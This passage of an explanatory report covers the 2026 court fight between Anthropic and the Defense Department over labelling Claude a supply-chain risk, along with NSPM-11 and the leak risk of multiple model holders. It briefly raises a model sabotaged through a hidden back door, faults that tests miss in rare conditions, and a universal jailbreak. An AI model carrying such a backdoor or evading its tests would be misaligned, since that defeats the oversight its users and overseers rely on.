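| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, District of Columbia |
| Decision | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2-1, September 25, 2026 |

On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Another judge had already reached different conclusions on the same issues, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

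In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude through a hidden back door. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

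Lin also doubted that officials had feared sabotage, because they had negotiated with Anthropic after designating it and were discussing using Mythos for sensitive work. Lin wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

The appeals court reached the opposite result a month later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the department could not use the same version forever.

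Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" referred to deceptive, subversive acts, since it followed words such as "sabotage", and that the law did not cover a contractor who openly enforced restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to give in to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict more sharply over free speech than over what the statutes mean. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while Katsas held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On the statutes, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

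Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the military already has, but it decides how the next version behaves. The department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. These tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks, but they could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

The appeals ruling kept Claude out of the department's systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending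 in late November.

### The case for each side

The government bases its case on democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the members of Congress, who write the laws, but they don't elect AI executives. If each supplier could forbid lawful operations it disliked, the rules for using force would depend partly on private contracts that voters could neither read nor change. In this view, anyone who thinks the law allows too much surveillance can ask Congress to change it.

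Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their software will work. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. There might be no time for that call during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on.

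Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It argues that a developer may decide what to sell, and sometimes has a duty to refuse. An engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse under tanks should not certify it for tanks, even if driving tanks over it is legal. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it has good reason to know where the model fails. Limiting use to what is "lawful" may also protect people less than it seems to, because the executive branch writes its own rules on autonomous weapons and often interprets surveillance law in secret.

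A refusal also leaves the government free to buy or build something else. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Besides ending a purchase, a supply-chain label damages the company's reputation and its business with others.

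It matters a lot whether both sides know the limits in advance. Commanders can plan to use another tool if a limit is fixed, but not if they have to wait for an approval that might not come. The government's argument is therefore strong against relying on exceptions approved in real time. It is also a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weak reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

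The developer's argument weakens if very few companies can supply a capability, because if they all refused, they would in effect be making military policy. That was not the situation in February, when Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Because other vendors were available, Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of the two uses it opposed without preventing either use.

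### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their people rely on for missions. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University reports that an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations connects this requirement to the Anthropic dispute.

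As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it. They also had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

The requirement addresses a real weakness. Army drones that sent their video to a model on the developer's servers could lose access to it if the company went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or objected to the war. The Army could prevent this by running its own copy of the model or by putting the servers under government control.

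The same arrangement removes a possible check on abuse. Suppose officials illegally used the model to follow protesters' cars. A company that ran the servers might notice and cut them off. If the officials had their own copy, the company would not know what they were doing and could not stop them. Congress and the courts could still act, but only once someone told them about the abuse.

NSPM-11 prohibits unauthorized surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that it sets up no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement to enforce that rule. The only people responsible for stopping an abuse may therefore be the superiors of those committing it, or the people who ordered it.

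The change is small for Claude Gov because Anthropic already had no way to shut the model off. It matters more for systems that still run on a vendor's servers. A developer can refuse to sell a system, but it can't respond to anything it learns after the sale.

A company can't be relied on to protect civil liberties. It might ignore an abuse to keep a valuable customer, or cut off a legitimate operation for political reasons. An inspector general with access to records of how officials used the model could provide an outside check without giving a company the power to disable the model.

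### More holders, more chances of failure

Agencies that follow NSPM-11 may also increase the number of places that hold an advanced model, because they will want several suppliers and copies that no supplier controls. A simple calculation illustrates why the number matters, though its probabilities are not estimates for any real company or agency.

Suppose each holder has a probability of 0.98 of keeping a dangerous capability contained for a year, and that one holder's failure doesn't affect the others. The probability that all n holders succeed is:

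P(n) = 0.98ⁿ

One failure by any holder of the capability may be enough to lose control for good, so the risk grows with the number of holders. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that none fails that year is 98% with one holder, 82% with ten and 13% with a hundred. A hundred holders would be as safe as one only if each failed about once in 5,000 years.

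The result changes if the holders share a server. Suppose ten customers use a model through one company's server, and the model can leak only from there. If the server has a 0.98 probability of staying secure, the model has the same probability of staying contained. But sharing a supplier does not help if every customer also keeps a copy. If a breach at the supplier could also leak the model, it can leak from eleven places, and the probability of containment falls to 0.98¹¹, or about 0.80.

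A different disadvantage of a shared server is that its customers all fail together. Ten separate holders and ten customers of one server both average 0.2 failures a year, but the separate holders usually fail one at a time. Likewise, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have worked for all its customers, and the June order interrupted service to all of them.

The military therefore has good reason to want its own copy, even though each extra copy makes a leak more likely. The illustration leaves out differences in security between holders. A guarded military data center may be much safer than a startup's office, but a drone that carries the model across a front line is probably less safe than either.

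### Competence and control

Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that governments gain most from highly competent companies, but these are also the hardest to control. Strict control reduces the independence and speed that make them useful. A government cannot maximize both competence and control, so it keeps changing its approach.

In their theory, the choice depends on how fast technology is changing and how intense the competition with other powers is:

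| Technological change | Competition between powers | Expected approach |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Work with companies and pool skills |
| Strong | Moderate | Rely on voluntary guidelines |
| Moderate | Strong | Build the capability inside government |
| Strong | Strong | Impose binding rules and penalties |

Both pressures were strong in 2026, so the theory predicts binding rules and penalties. The "any lawful use" clause and NSPM-11 fit that prediction. The department also lost competence, as expected, by excluding a model that its own secretary had praised. The government found this loss hard to accept. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

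Other evidence fits Johansen and Kruck's theory less well. They expect precise rules with regular monitoring, but the supply-chain designation and the June export order were sudden decisions about one company. The government was also working on a voluntary framework for evaluating models and asking Congress for money to build its own "AI arsenal". In 2025 the nuclear security agency influenced Claude without any binding rule, by working with Anthropic on a classifier. Johansen and Kruck accept that approaches can overlap, but the more combinations their theory allows, the harder it is to prove wrong.

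Competition among suppliers can also ease the trade-off. If several companies offer equally good models, the department can exclude one without losing much competence. This helps explain why NSPM-11 calls for several vendors, though each new vendor is another company that must keep its models secure.

Johansen and Kruck count two things as control: reliable access to a technology and the ability to keep it from rivals. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over access. If Anthropic had accepted every demand, the Pentagon could have used Claude for any lawful purpose but would have gained no say over who else could buy it.
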